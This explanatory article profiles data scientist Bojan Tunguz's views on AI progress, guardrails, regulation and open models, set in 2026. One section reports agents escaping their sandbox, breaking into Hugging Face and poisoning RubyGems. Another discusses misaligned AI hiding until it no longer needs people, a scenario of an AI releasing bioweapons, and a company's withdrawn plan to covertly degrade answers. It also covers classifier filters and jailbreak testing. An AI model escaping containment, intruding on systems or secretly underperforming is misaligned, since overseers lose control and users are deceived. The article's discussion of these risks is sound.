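# Bojan Tunguz's public views on AI risk, regulation and acceleration

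## Tunguz's career and his X account

Bojan Tunguz is a data scientist and former theoretical physicist who writes about artificial intelligence on X (formerly Twitter), where he had about 286,000 followers in June 2026. He became known through machine learning competitions, spent several years at the chip company NVIDIA and has founded a company, TabulAI. On X he comments on the pace of AI progress and on the restrictions that AI companies put on their models, usually in a sentence or two and often as a joke. His views are therefore easy to overstate, and his background is useful context because the posts seldom explain his reasoning.

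### From Sarajevo to NVIDIA

Tunguz is a native of Sarajevo. He fled to Croatia during the war and then came to the United States as a high-school exchange student, according to *Bojan Tunguz*, his author page on NVIDIA's developer site. *From Academia to Kaggle and H2O.ai* (Pandey, 2019) gives 1993 as the year he arrived. AI Speakers Agency's *Bojan Tunguz* lists a bachelor's degree in physics and a master's in applied physics from Stanford, and a doctorate in physics from the University of Illinois. *Interview with Kaggle GrandMaster* (Bhutani, 2018) instead lists the master's in physics and the doctorate in applied physics. None of these profiles dates the degrees. He also taught physics at Stanford, Illinois and two smaller colleges, Rhodes and DePauw.

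Tunguz told Pandey that he left physics because academic jobs were hard to find in an oversaturated field, and ten times harder to find for an immigrant. He tried technical writing and small-scale desktop manufacturing before he discovered data science. Online courses, bootcamps and small consulting projects did not get him into the field, he told De Luce (2021) in *Grandmaster Bojan Tunguz on what it takes to break Kaggle’s Top 10*, an interview for the news site The Business of Business. His results on Kaggle, a website that runs machine learning competitions, helped him get his first two jobs at technology startups.

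Those two employers were ZestFinance, where he built machine learning models, and Figure, where he was a data scientist. Both jobs came before December 2018, when Bhutani described him as a recent arrival at H2O.ai, a machine learning software company. There he worked with clients and helped develop Driverless AI, a product that automates much of building predictive models. He was still at H2O.ai in September 2019.

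Tunguz joined NVIDIA at the end of 2019, according to his October 2025 newsletter post, the opening of which appears on Reletter's directory page for *Bojan's Newsletter*. His departure date is less clear. The podcast Infinite Loops introduced him as a senior systems software engineer at NVIDIA on 5 October 2023, and by June 2026 he was a former employee. An undated AI Speakers Agency profile also lists the job as a past one. His Reletter profile still placed him at NVIDIA some time after October 2025, but people often forget to update such profiles, so this is weak evidence that he still worked there. TabulAI's founding date is also uncertain.

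### Kaggle and the title of grandmaster

In a Kaggle competition, a company or research group publishes a dataset and a question. Home Credit, a lender, wanted to know, for example, which loan applicants would fail to repay. Competitors trained models on records of past applicants and their outcomes, then uploaded a prediction for each applicant in a second set that didn't include the outcomes. Kaggle scores predictions against answers that only it and the host can see, and a public leaderboard shows every team's position.

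Competitors can abuse the public leaderboard by repeatedly submitting small variations and keeping whatever raises their score, so Kaggle holds back some of the answers for the final ranking. According to Lam's *Decoding Kaggle's 2023 AI Report*, experienced competitors respond by repeatedly testing their models on parts of the training data that they kept out of training. They often enter a model that scores worse on the public leaderboard if it does better in their own tests.

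Kaggle awards its highest tier, "grandmaster", separately in four categories: competitions, datasets, notebooks (shared code, formerly called kernels) and discussion. Tunguz told De Luce that the competition title is by far the hardest to earn and that the other three are less "objective", since they depend on how popular a person's contributions are with other users. In December 2018 he was a grandmaster in discussion only. By September 2019 he also had the notebooks title and was one solo gold medal short of the competitions title. By June 2021 he had become the first person to reach the top 10 in all four categories. Onalytica's *Bojan Tunguz*, an undated profile from his NVIDIA years, says he held all four positions at the same time.

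His best-known win is the 2018 Home Credit competition, where his team, Home Aloan, finished first among more than 7,000 teams. It was the largest Kaggle competition up to that point. He has also won one other Kaggle competition, competing alone. NVIDIA credits him with seven competition gold medals, and his work in one of those competitions, which involved classifying images of human proteins, went into a paper in the journal *Nature Methods*. Outside Kaggle, he was one of ten people on the winning team in the 2020 Twitter RecSys Challenge, according to a copy of XGBoost's documentation on Rust Digger. The task was to predict which tweets a given user would like, share or reply to.

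Tunguz's record shows a talent for prediction and another for knowing what an online crowd will reward. He told Pandey that success in Kaggle's discussion forums takes an understanding of what to post, when to post it and what other users will find useful or amusing. He was also once a top-10 reviewer on Amazon.

### Tabular data and XGBoost

Tunguz specialises in tabular data, which is information arranged in rows and columns, such as a spreadsheet of loan applicants with a row for each person and columns for income, age and debts. Lam quotes his remark that between 50% and 90% of working data scientists use it as their main type of data. He had earlier been keen on natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced today's chatbots, but he told Onalytica that it had become "very hard to keep pace with", which is partly why he came to focus on tabular data.

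His favourite tool for tables is XGBoost, a free software library that Tianqi Chen introduced in 2014. It makes predictions with decision trees. A tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about a row (is the income above 40,000? is there an earlier missed payment?), and each path through the questions ends in a score. One tree predicts poorly, so XGBoost builds many and adds up their scores. *OmegAMP* (2025), a paper on designing antimicrobial molecules that uses XGBoost along the way, writes the prediction for row $x_i$ as

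$$\hat{y}_i = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_i)\right)$$

Here $f_k(x_i)$ is the score that tree $k$ gives the row, $K$ is the number of trees, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If three trees give an applicant scores of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 0.7, and $\sigma(0.7)$ is about 0.67, so the model's estimated chance of default is about 67%.

XGBoost builds the trees one after another, and each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left. It does this by minimizing a total that, as *OmegAMP* sets it out, has two parts:

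$$\sum_{\text{rows } i} \text{error}(\hat{y}_i, y_i) \; + \sum_{\text{trees } k} \text{complexity}(f_k)$$

The first sum grows as the predictions $\hat{y}_i$ move away from the true outcomes $y_i$. The second grows as the trees get more complicated, which makes the model less likely to memorize its training data. A typical model is small by the standards of modern AI. KDnuggets' *Training Models with XGBoost in Your Browser* walks through an example with 100 trees, each at most six questions deep. The example runs entirely in a browser tab, using TrainXGB, a website that Tunguz presents as his own work on his X profile.

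Since at least January 2021, Tunguz has posted many variations of the sentence "XGBoost is all you need". It plays on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models. XGBoosting's *XGBoost is all you need* treats the phrase as a playful exaggeration and collects ten of these posts from 2021 to 2024, including one in the voice of the Bene Gesserit, the sisterhood in the *Dune* novels.

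Tunguz's joke made a serious claim, which held up well for some years. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon (2021), in *Tabular Data*, compared XGBoost with several neural networks designed for tables by other researchers. XGBoost did better across the datasets, including those from the papers that had proposed the networks, and needed much less tuning. But a combination of XGBoost and the networks beat XGBoost alone, so "all you need" was already too strong. The claim has since come under more pressure from large pre-trained models, which Tunguz used to joke that nobody needed for tabular data. Fortune (2025) reported on Prior Labs, a German startup whose founders had published in *Nature* a pre-trained model that can be applied to almost any table and, by Fortune's account, predicts missing entries better than any earlier method. SiliconANGLE's *Fundamental launches with $255M and an AI model optimized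 for tabular data* (2026) covered another company with the same ambition.

### What he is in a position to judge

Some of this experience is relevant to arguments about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A person who has competed for years on hidden test data knows how a model can do very well on a public leaderboard and then fail on new cases, a problem central to many disputes about AI progress. Tunguz also has some direct experience with filtering text. His team came third in a Kaggle competition to detect toxic comments, and AI companies use similar classifiers as part of their guardrails, the restrictions on what a model will answer or do. He therefore has some basis for a view on how often such filters block the wrong thing.

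He has no comparable grounding on catastrophe. An XGBoost model returns a number for each row of data and takes no actions, while fears about frontier models mostly concern systems that act for long periods and might behave differently when nobody is testing them. Forecasts of catastrophe can't be checked against hidden answers, as Kaggle entries are, because the event has never happened. Kaggle also doesn't reward understanding why a model works. Lam notes that competitions reward black boxes as long as they score well, whereas much safety research tries to understand what happens inside them. Tunguz's published biographies don't mention him training a frontier model or doing safety research. Many such models are trained on NVIDIA's chips, but his newsletter profile connects his work at the company with RAPIDS, a set of tools for running ordinary data science on those chips.

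Tunguz's physics background does not make him an expert on AI risk. When De Luce asked how physics had led to his present career, he said the short answer was that it hadn't. He did credit it with a "probabilistic mindset", the habit of weighing possible outcomes by their likelihood instead of treating them as all-or-nothing. That habit is useful for thinking about AI risk, though it does not provide the probabilities. People who build frontier models also disagree widely about the danger, so his lack of credentials is a reason to look for his arguments rather than assume he is wrong.

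### The account

Tunguz calls himself a "Memelord" in his X profile, and much of the account fits that label. In mid-2026 the news aggregator Digg ran an automatic classifier on 200 of his posts. The classifier rated 23.6% of them as humorous and 19.5% as provocative. Advances in AI were the largest topic, and AI risk was not among the topics listed.

These figures are a rough guide at best. A machine assigned the labels, and machines are unreliable at detecting irony. The first percentage cannot be a plain count of posts, since 23.6% of 200 is 47.2, so Digg presumably counted or weighted labels in some other way. The 200 posts also cover a short period for someone who posts often. The list can also omit topics he posts about. In June 2026 he posted about the singularity, a predicted point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to foresee or follow, and about Anthropic's restrictions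 on its models. A classifier could easily have labeled both as AI advances.

In 2018 Bhutani remarked that whenever a Kaggle competition opened, Tunguz would soon tweet that he was near the top of the leaderboard. "LOL, my tweets are usually just a joke," Tunguz replied. He had only uploaded the sample file that comes with the competition, in a race with friends to get on the board first. His reply was about those leaderboard tweets, so it doesn't settle whether a post about AI policy eight years later is meant seriously, and each post has to be judged separately.

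Tunguz writes longer pieces in a Substack newsletter, *Bojan's Newsletter*. Its 2025 posts include several on new AI products and others on home insurance and grade inflation.

The profile also contains the tag "e/xgb", apparently a play on "e/acc", which is short for effective accelerationism, the view that AI should be developed faster and with few restrictions. Supporters put "e/acc" next to their names online. Tunguz's version replaces "acc" with an abbreviation of XGBoost, a software library, which might signal sympathy, mockery or fondness for XGBoost. A newsletter post of 1 March 2025 has the subtitle "We be accelerating a wee bit more". Its title, "A Couple of Whirlwind Weeks in AI", suggests that the subtitle is a comment on how fast things were moving, and neither it nor the tag states a position on regulation.

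Accelerationists mostly argue against the case for caution based on existential risk. In this debate, the term means the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. "AI risk" is broader and includes lost jobs, fraud and biased decisions, which can do great harm but which people can recover from.

A "doomer" is someone who thinks such a catastrophe is likely enough to justify slowing or stopping AI development. The word is usually mocking, and it can refer to someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain or to someone who puts the chance at 10% and considers that risk far too high.

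Open models are a separate question that people often confuse with the others. Anyone may download an open model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and run or modify the model on their own machine without asking its developer. Users can also remove the model's guardrails, and the developer can't recall the copies. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that Tunguz wrote about twice in January 2025, is an open model.

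## His views on AI catastrophe and the speed of progress

On 6 June 2026 Tunguz posted that the singularity is "much closer than people realize". This is his clearest known statement about where AI is heading, but it is about speed, not danger. No dated post or interview has surfaced in which he gives a view on existential risk, doomers or a pause in AI development, or argues about catastrophe with someone who warns of it. He posts so often that he may well have done all of these things, but his views on them can't be inferred from his jokes or his interest in new AI products.

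The tone of a post on X is a bad guide to what its writer believes, as one response to a widely read AI warning of 2026 shows. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the post had more than 150 million views after two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), reposted Coxon, called him "correct" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger meant it, although Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, thought his tone would have suited an announcement that many Anthropic employees like *Magic: The Gathering*.

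Hubinger's comment made his repost a statement of belief. A repost without a comment isn't one, since people also share things they find silly or merely interesting. In his June post, Tunguz made a claim but gave no reason for it. The "e/xgb" tag in his profile is a pun, which is hard to use as evidence of his views unless he explains it elsewhere. No general argument from him for acceleration has surfaced.

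### The singularity post

Tunguz jokes often, but the forecast in his June post is probably sincere, since it fits his earlier remarks about how quickly the field moves.

The forecast is also hard to check, because Tunguz named no date or milestone and his comparison depends on what "people" expect. Someone who thinks that most people expect the singularity in 2080 could call 2050 "much closer". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was more specific in an update of 10 November 2026 that Wennerberg summarizes. On the current path, the group expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that can match an AI company's employees, sometime in 2027. The company could then use that system to improve AI, and each improved version would be better at producing the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. If 2027 ends without such a system, the group will have been wrong.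 Tunguz's forecast has no such deadline, though it would be unfair to hold a one-line post to the same standard.

The comparison also shows that the post is weak evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is. The AI Futures Project agrees that powerful AI is closer than most people realize, and its members are alarmed for that reason. If recursive self-improvement begins on the current path, they write, "we're in a very bad position." A reader who didn't know Tunguz wrote the post could attribute it to either an enthusiast or a doomer.

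Robert Scoble, a technology commentator, replied to the post. He is known for promoting new technology rather than safety, so his reply doesn't provide the missing debate about catastrophe.

### Whether fast progress can be safe

A person can consistently believe that AI is advancing very fast and that it won't cause a catastrophe, but they have to expect either that people will keep control of powerful AI or that it will be benign without their control. Tunguz doesn't argue for either view in any known post.

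A little arithmetic shows how much depends on that missing step. Suppose that only very powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Then, over any given period,

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{powerful AI}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{powerful AI})$$

The last term is the chance of catastrophe if powerful AI does arrive. Someone who gives powerful AI only a 5% chance of arriving within ten years can't put the ten-year risk above 5%, however pessimistic they are about control. Someone who gives it a 90% chance can keep the total below 1% only by believing that powerful AI, once it exists, has at most about a 1.1% chance of ending in catastrophe over the same period. These numbers are illustrative, and Tunguz has offered none of his own. Someone who expects fast progress therefore loses the easiest reason for calm, which is that the problem is a long way off.

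Believing that the singularity is close also takes away another common reason for dismissing AI catastrophe. Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, has called the apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products and draws attention away from more ordinary harms. When Wennerberg asked at a talk by Marx why existential-risk activists and opponents of data centers have so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. Marx's dismissal rests partly on the claim that talk of doom makes the products sound more capable than they are, but anyone who thinks the singularity is close already accepts an even higher estimate of what AI can do.

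In *P(doom)* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher offers one reason for optimism about control, which is that people can turn off today's misbehaving systems once they find them. This is a sensible point about 2026, but it is harder to extend to a singularity, which by definition involves change too fast for people to follow. They may notice the problem too late for an off switch to help. An optimist could answer that other AI systems will monitor the dangerous ones at the same speed. That may be right, but it assumes that the monitoring systems are reliable, and the two sides already disagree about whether AI systems will be reliable.

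Much of the disagreement may also come from different ideas of what counts as "fast". In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to pace the frontier, and by Ronacher's account Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk then said they wanted the same. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that opponents of pacing imagine progress that is very quick by historical standards but still far slower than what supporters of pacing fear. Most people who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, he writes, want AI to move at least as fast as their opponents want it to. He quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to braking and pacing to leaving off a rocket engine that would take a car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour.

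If Tunguz uses "singularity" in its strict sense, he is forecasting runaway acceleration in AI progress. If he uses it loosely, to mean a few years of startling products, he might be content with the speed that the signatories want.

A person could also believe the danger of catastrophe is real and still oppose slowing AI down, because they consider concentrated power worse. Mowshowitz concedes that pacing AI means giving some group of people a way to steer part of the world's future, and that there are reasons to worry about this. Someone who expects the singularity soon could coherently hold this position, but one sentence about timing is not enough evidence to attribute it to Tunguz.

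### The case that an optimist has to answer

People who expect both fast progress and disaster usually argue that AI systems will become good enough to do AI research, that progress will then outrun human oversight, and that the resulting systems will be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Such a system might behave well until it no longer needs people. *AI 2027*, a scenario on the AI Futures Project's website, has a branch in which an AI secretly spreads biological weapons through major cities, sets them all off at once and uses drones to kill most of the survivors. The scenario is one imagined path, and its details could all be wrong without weakening the argument much, because the argument depends on the earlier steps.

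The estimates that go with this argument are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and periods. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, responded to the AI Futures Project's update by estimating a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI stops a person from living normally within a year. He included collateral damage from major wars or the release of bioweapons, which could be terrible without being existential. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the death of all humans within ten years. Ronacher gives Amodei's range as 10–25% and describes it only as the chance of "something bad happening". Coxon and Hubinger agreed in public, but Coxon was referring to the end of the decade and Hubinger to the next ten years. Averaging these numbers or treating them as measurements would be misleading. They do show that some people close to the technology combine short timelines with serious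 fear, so a person who expects rapid progress may still be worried about it.

Critics of the warnings fairly complain about a lack of evidence. Forlini objected that Coxon named no project that companies could shut down, no law that would help and no specific occasion on which managers ignored a danger. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that public fear would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, noted that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, which is good evidence that he is sincere but doesn't show that he is right. His critics mostly showed that he hadn't proved the danger, which could still be real.

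### AI agents outside their limits in 2026

The incidents of 2026 gave both sides something more concrete to argue about. The incidents involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, for instance by running code and using websites.

In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Forlini suggests that Coxon's warning spread so widely a little later partly because the agents had done something that would be a crime if a person did it. Ronacher adds that agents also poisoned RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. Such an attack can spread well beyond the library because programmers routinely build its packages into their own software.

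These cases are strong evidence that present systems are poorly controlled. OpenAI's test environment didn't contain its agents. Detection is also a problem for optimists like Ronacher, because his off switch works only after somebody notices that something is wrong. Ronacher recognizes this, and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic now operate at such a scale that they can be completely blind to what their systems are doing.

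Escaping a test environment and breaking into a website is far from causing human extinction, and it doesn't show that an agent wants to survive or harm people. To threaten humanity, a system would also have to resist shutdown, keep running without its developer and gain the means to kill on an enormous scale. The reported incidents don't include an agent doing any of these. Ronacher thinks the world is nowhere near an agent that copies its own weights to other machines to survive. He worries mainly about what AI does to people outside the companies that build it.

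But the small scale of the harm from today's agents is weak evidence that later agents will be safe. The public knows only about the incidents that somebody found and disclosed, and a more capable system might be better at avoiding notice. Ronacher also thinks self-copying is entirely possible in principle, and that the main obstacle is that companies guard their weights as valuable property. If he is right, an important protection against runaway AI is a side effect of commercial secrecy, and it doesn't exist for open models, whose weights anyone can already copy.

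Both sides can therefore accept every reported fact about these incidents and still disagree about extinction. A different kind of evidence would do much more to resolve the disagreement, such as an agent that kept itself running on outside computers after its developer tried to shut it down.

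## His objections to guardrails, AI laws and limits on open models

On 10 June 2026 Tunguz posted a joke about "Our Anthropic overlords" deciding which prompts "the peasants" may use. The post had 277,600 views after about eleven hours, according to Digg, which reproduces it. He then compared AI guardrails to the way social media companies had moderated their users. The posts concerned a product that Anthropic had released the day before.

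Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, replied to Tunguz. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism known online as Beff Jezos, supported Tunguz. That support is weak evidence that Tunguz shares Verdon's wider views, since Anthropic's critics that week included people who take AI risk very seriously.

### What Anthropic had restricted

The product was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic described as a Mythos-class model that it had "made safe for general use". In April Anthropic had given another model of that class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software, because it was so good at hacking.

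Much of that safety comes from classifiers, separate AI systems that detect misuse and can stop Fable from answering. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. The same happens with suspected distillation, the use of Fable's answers to train a competing model. A model trained this way could have many of Fable's abilities without its guardrails.

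Anthropic admitted that it had made these filters stricter than it would like. It estimated that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a biologist would run into them far more often, because Anthropic sends most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus. On the day of Tunguz's post, even "What is protein?" triggered the switch to Opus, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. A day later, Fable answered the question normally.

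The restriction that caused the most anger appeared on page 13 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with the model. The company wrote that it would make Fable less effective at helping people develop frontier language models without telling them, so weaker answers would look like Fable's best effort. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original wording, which gives examples of how this could work. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt before the model processed it. It could use steering vectors, which shift the model's internal calculations to move its answers in a chosen direction. It could also train a small number of weights to change how the model behaves on these requests.

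Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were still alarmed, because none of them could tell whether a poor answer had been degraded. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who argues for open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported accusations of "secret sabotage". Anthropic backed down late on 10 June. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its statement to Wired: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize". Requests that Anthropic flags as frontier model development now go to Opus openly, like the others.

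Tunguz's joke could refer to either kind of restriction. The timing suggests he meant the hidden limit, which dominated criticism of Fable that day, but a complaint about who may use which prompts fits the visible filters better. Anthropic dropped the secrecy almost at once and kept the filters, so if he objected mainly to the secrecy, he got most of what he wanted.

### A private company deciding what counts as harm

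The joke makes a serious objection that a private company decides what counts as harm for everyone who uses its product. "Peasants" is an exaggeration, but Anthropic did create two classes of user. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies get Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters, and Anthropic planned to lift the biology filters for a small number of researchers. Everyone else gets Fable. Anthropic consults the US government about who gets access, but ordinary users have no say.

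Anthropic also keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. It has promised not to train new models on the data and to log every time a person looks at it. A business that doesn't want its prompts stored has to use a different model.

The comparison with social media describes well how the rules work. A company writes them for a huge number of people, software enforces most of them, and harmless users get caught. The hidden limit closely resembled shadowbanning, where a platform shows a person's posts to fewer people without telling them. The comparison is weaker as an explanation of why the rules exist. Moderators mostly judge what people say to one another, and reasonable people disagree about whether a rude or misleading post does any harm. Hardly anyone disputes that an attack on a hospital's computers is harmful, but people disagree about whether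 answering a particular question makes such an attack more likely, which is at least partly a question of fact.

Anthropic's argument for the filters depends on "uplift", meaning help toward serious harm that a person couldn't get elsewhere, such as from a search engine. Mythos-class models can find a software flaw, write code that exploits it and carry out other stages of an intrusion, such as moving between machines. A security engineer testing an employer's network asks many of the same questions as a criminal, so a filter that stops the criminal will often stop the engineer too.

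Biology presents the same problem. Anthropic tested its models on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell better than specialized protein models did, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result falls far short of showing that the models could design a pandemic virus, but it shows why Anthropic no longer trusts a filter that covers only a narrow list of weapons questions.

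Even an accurate filter will stop mostly innocent people if dangerous requests are rare. Let $p$ be the share of requests that are dangerous, $t$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged request is dangerous is then

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the filter catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it stops 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 19,998 harmless ones, so only about 0.5% of what it flags is dangerous. These numbers are invented, but any filter for a rare danger has this problem. People who think of the typical blocked user will find the filter absurd, while those who think of the 99 dangerous requests it stops may consider the false flags a small burden, especially since the harmless users still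 get an answer from Opus.

The filters are only worth their drawbacks if attackers can't get around them. Anthropic reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing in an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the guardrails across a wide range of requests. One outside partner also sent Fable single harmful requests about cyberattacks, in some cases with one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short initial test, and Anthropic thinks that preventing all of them is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people who use them. This aim is reasonable but modest, and it means the filters serve to reduce and delay misuse.

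Some of Anthropic's harshest critics accept some of its restrictions. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert calls the company "intellectually consistent" for filtering cybersecurity and biology, but criticizes the limit on AI development. Willison would like Anthropic to drop that category of restriction entirely. Mowshowitz considers the secrecy a serious mistake but thinks the company has legitimate reasons for not wanting others to build frontier models with Fable.

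The limit on AI development is also where Anthropic is most open to the charge of self-interest, because it hinders competitors whatever the motive. Finbarr Timbers, an AI researcher, has defended Anthropic's sincerity. Anthropic's conduct gives that defense some support, since it turned away customers by keeping Mythos from general sale in April, and filters that annoy paying users are unlikely to be meant to make money. Mowshowitz allows that the motives could include both competition and safety.

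Tunguz's objection applies even if Anthropic is sincere. A company can believe everything it says about safety and still be the wrong body to decide for everyone else. A greedy company could also happen to block the right requests. Similarly, Tunguz's former employer NVIDIA gains from more AI development, which is a reason to check his argument but not to ignore it.

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, also accused Anthropic of consolidating power. The center's motives can also be questioned, since its head, Dan Hendrycks, was advising Elon Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2024).

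If Anthropic shouldn't make these decisions, the question is who should. Two days after Tunguz's post, the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Fable. Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, so it cut off everybody, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026). The essay argues that the order won't help because the danger comes from the general rise in AI capabilities, not from any one model. Anthropic later restored access, but until then, users who resented being sent to Opus were worse off under the government's decision than under the company's. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with adjusted safeguards but still reserved the less restricted Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

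### SB 1047 and later laws

A person who dislikes a company's rules might oppose government rules even more, or might prefer that elected legislators write them. No post by Tunguz has surfaced on SB 1047, California's divisive 2024 AI bill, or on later proposals. His name isn't among the 228 on an *Open Letter* that asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, though Verdon and at least two NVIDIA employees signed it. This is weak evidence of his view, since most people who disliked the bill probably didn't sign either.

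SB 1047 covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers (The Markup, *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024). In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), published by the investment firm a16z, Midha warned that developers would be liable for what others did with modified versions of their models, which a company that releases open weights can't control. In his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, accused a16z and the startup investor Y Combinator of misdescribing the bill. The final text required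 a shutdown only of copies that the developer controlled, and it shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by whether people used them in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

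### Open models

No dated post has surfaced in which Tunguz argues for open models. He wrote about DeepSeek R1, an open model, in January 2025, but that alone doesn't show that he favors such models. Open models are the most direct way around a gatekeeper, though looser rules at Anthropic or a choice of closed models with different rules would also meet his complaint.

Others have argued for open models in terms very close to his joke. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way for an AI to be truly the user's own property, and suggests that this could one day separate "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs". The suspension of Fable in June illustrates the difference, since a company that ran an open model on its own machines would have kept working that week.

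There is also a safety argument for openness. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the research group fast.ai, argues that wide access lets more people, with more kinds of expertise, find and counter threats, as in computer security. It also warns that tight control would concentrate power in a few hands. Anthropic's hidden limit illustrates how access affects scrutiny. A researcher with a model's weights can test the model directly, while one who uses it through a company's service has to trust that the company hasn't altered the answers.

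Limits on open models may also affect competition. Siddhartha Jain, one of the NVIDIA employees who signed the letter against SB 1047, wrote that open-source developers depend on models that large organizations have already trained. If those organizations stop releasing weights, small companies and universities will have to use closed models on whatever terms the owners set.

The drawback of openness is that the developer can't take a release back or keep its guardrails in place. Anyone running the model can easily leave out a separate filter like Fable's. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusals depend on the weights, so anyone with the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, until it mostly stops refusing.

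Astral Codex Ten counts criminal use as a drawback of open weights, because no gatekeeper controls who uses the models. How much this matters depends on how many of the crimes would have happened anyway, since a criminal without an open model might still jailbreak a closed one or manage without AI.

In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026), Lambert argued that the alarm over a possible open version of Mythos could itself weaken cyber defense. He pointed out that people had also called open models extremely dangerous in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2, and in 2023, when it released GPT-4. That record is a good reason to be skeptical of such warnings, but those models were far weaker than Mythos, so it is only modestly reassuring about an open model with Mythos's hacking skills.

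Openness is also easier to defend in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws before anyone attacks. A software company can send out a patch in hours, whereas a vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop and longer to distribute. A person could therefore consistently support releasing a model that is good at hacking and oppose releasing one that is good at designing biological viruses.

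Anthropic's guardrails keep an ability from criminals only until somebody releases an open model that has it. If that takes a year, defenders have time to repair their software with the help of Mythos, but if it takes only a month, many harmless users will have gone without Fable's answers for little benefit. Tunguz's complaint is therefore stronger the faster open models catch up, unless governments restrict those models too, which would leave even more decisions to a few gatekeepers.
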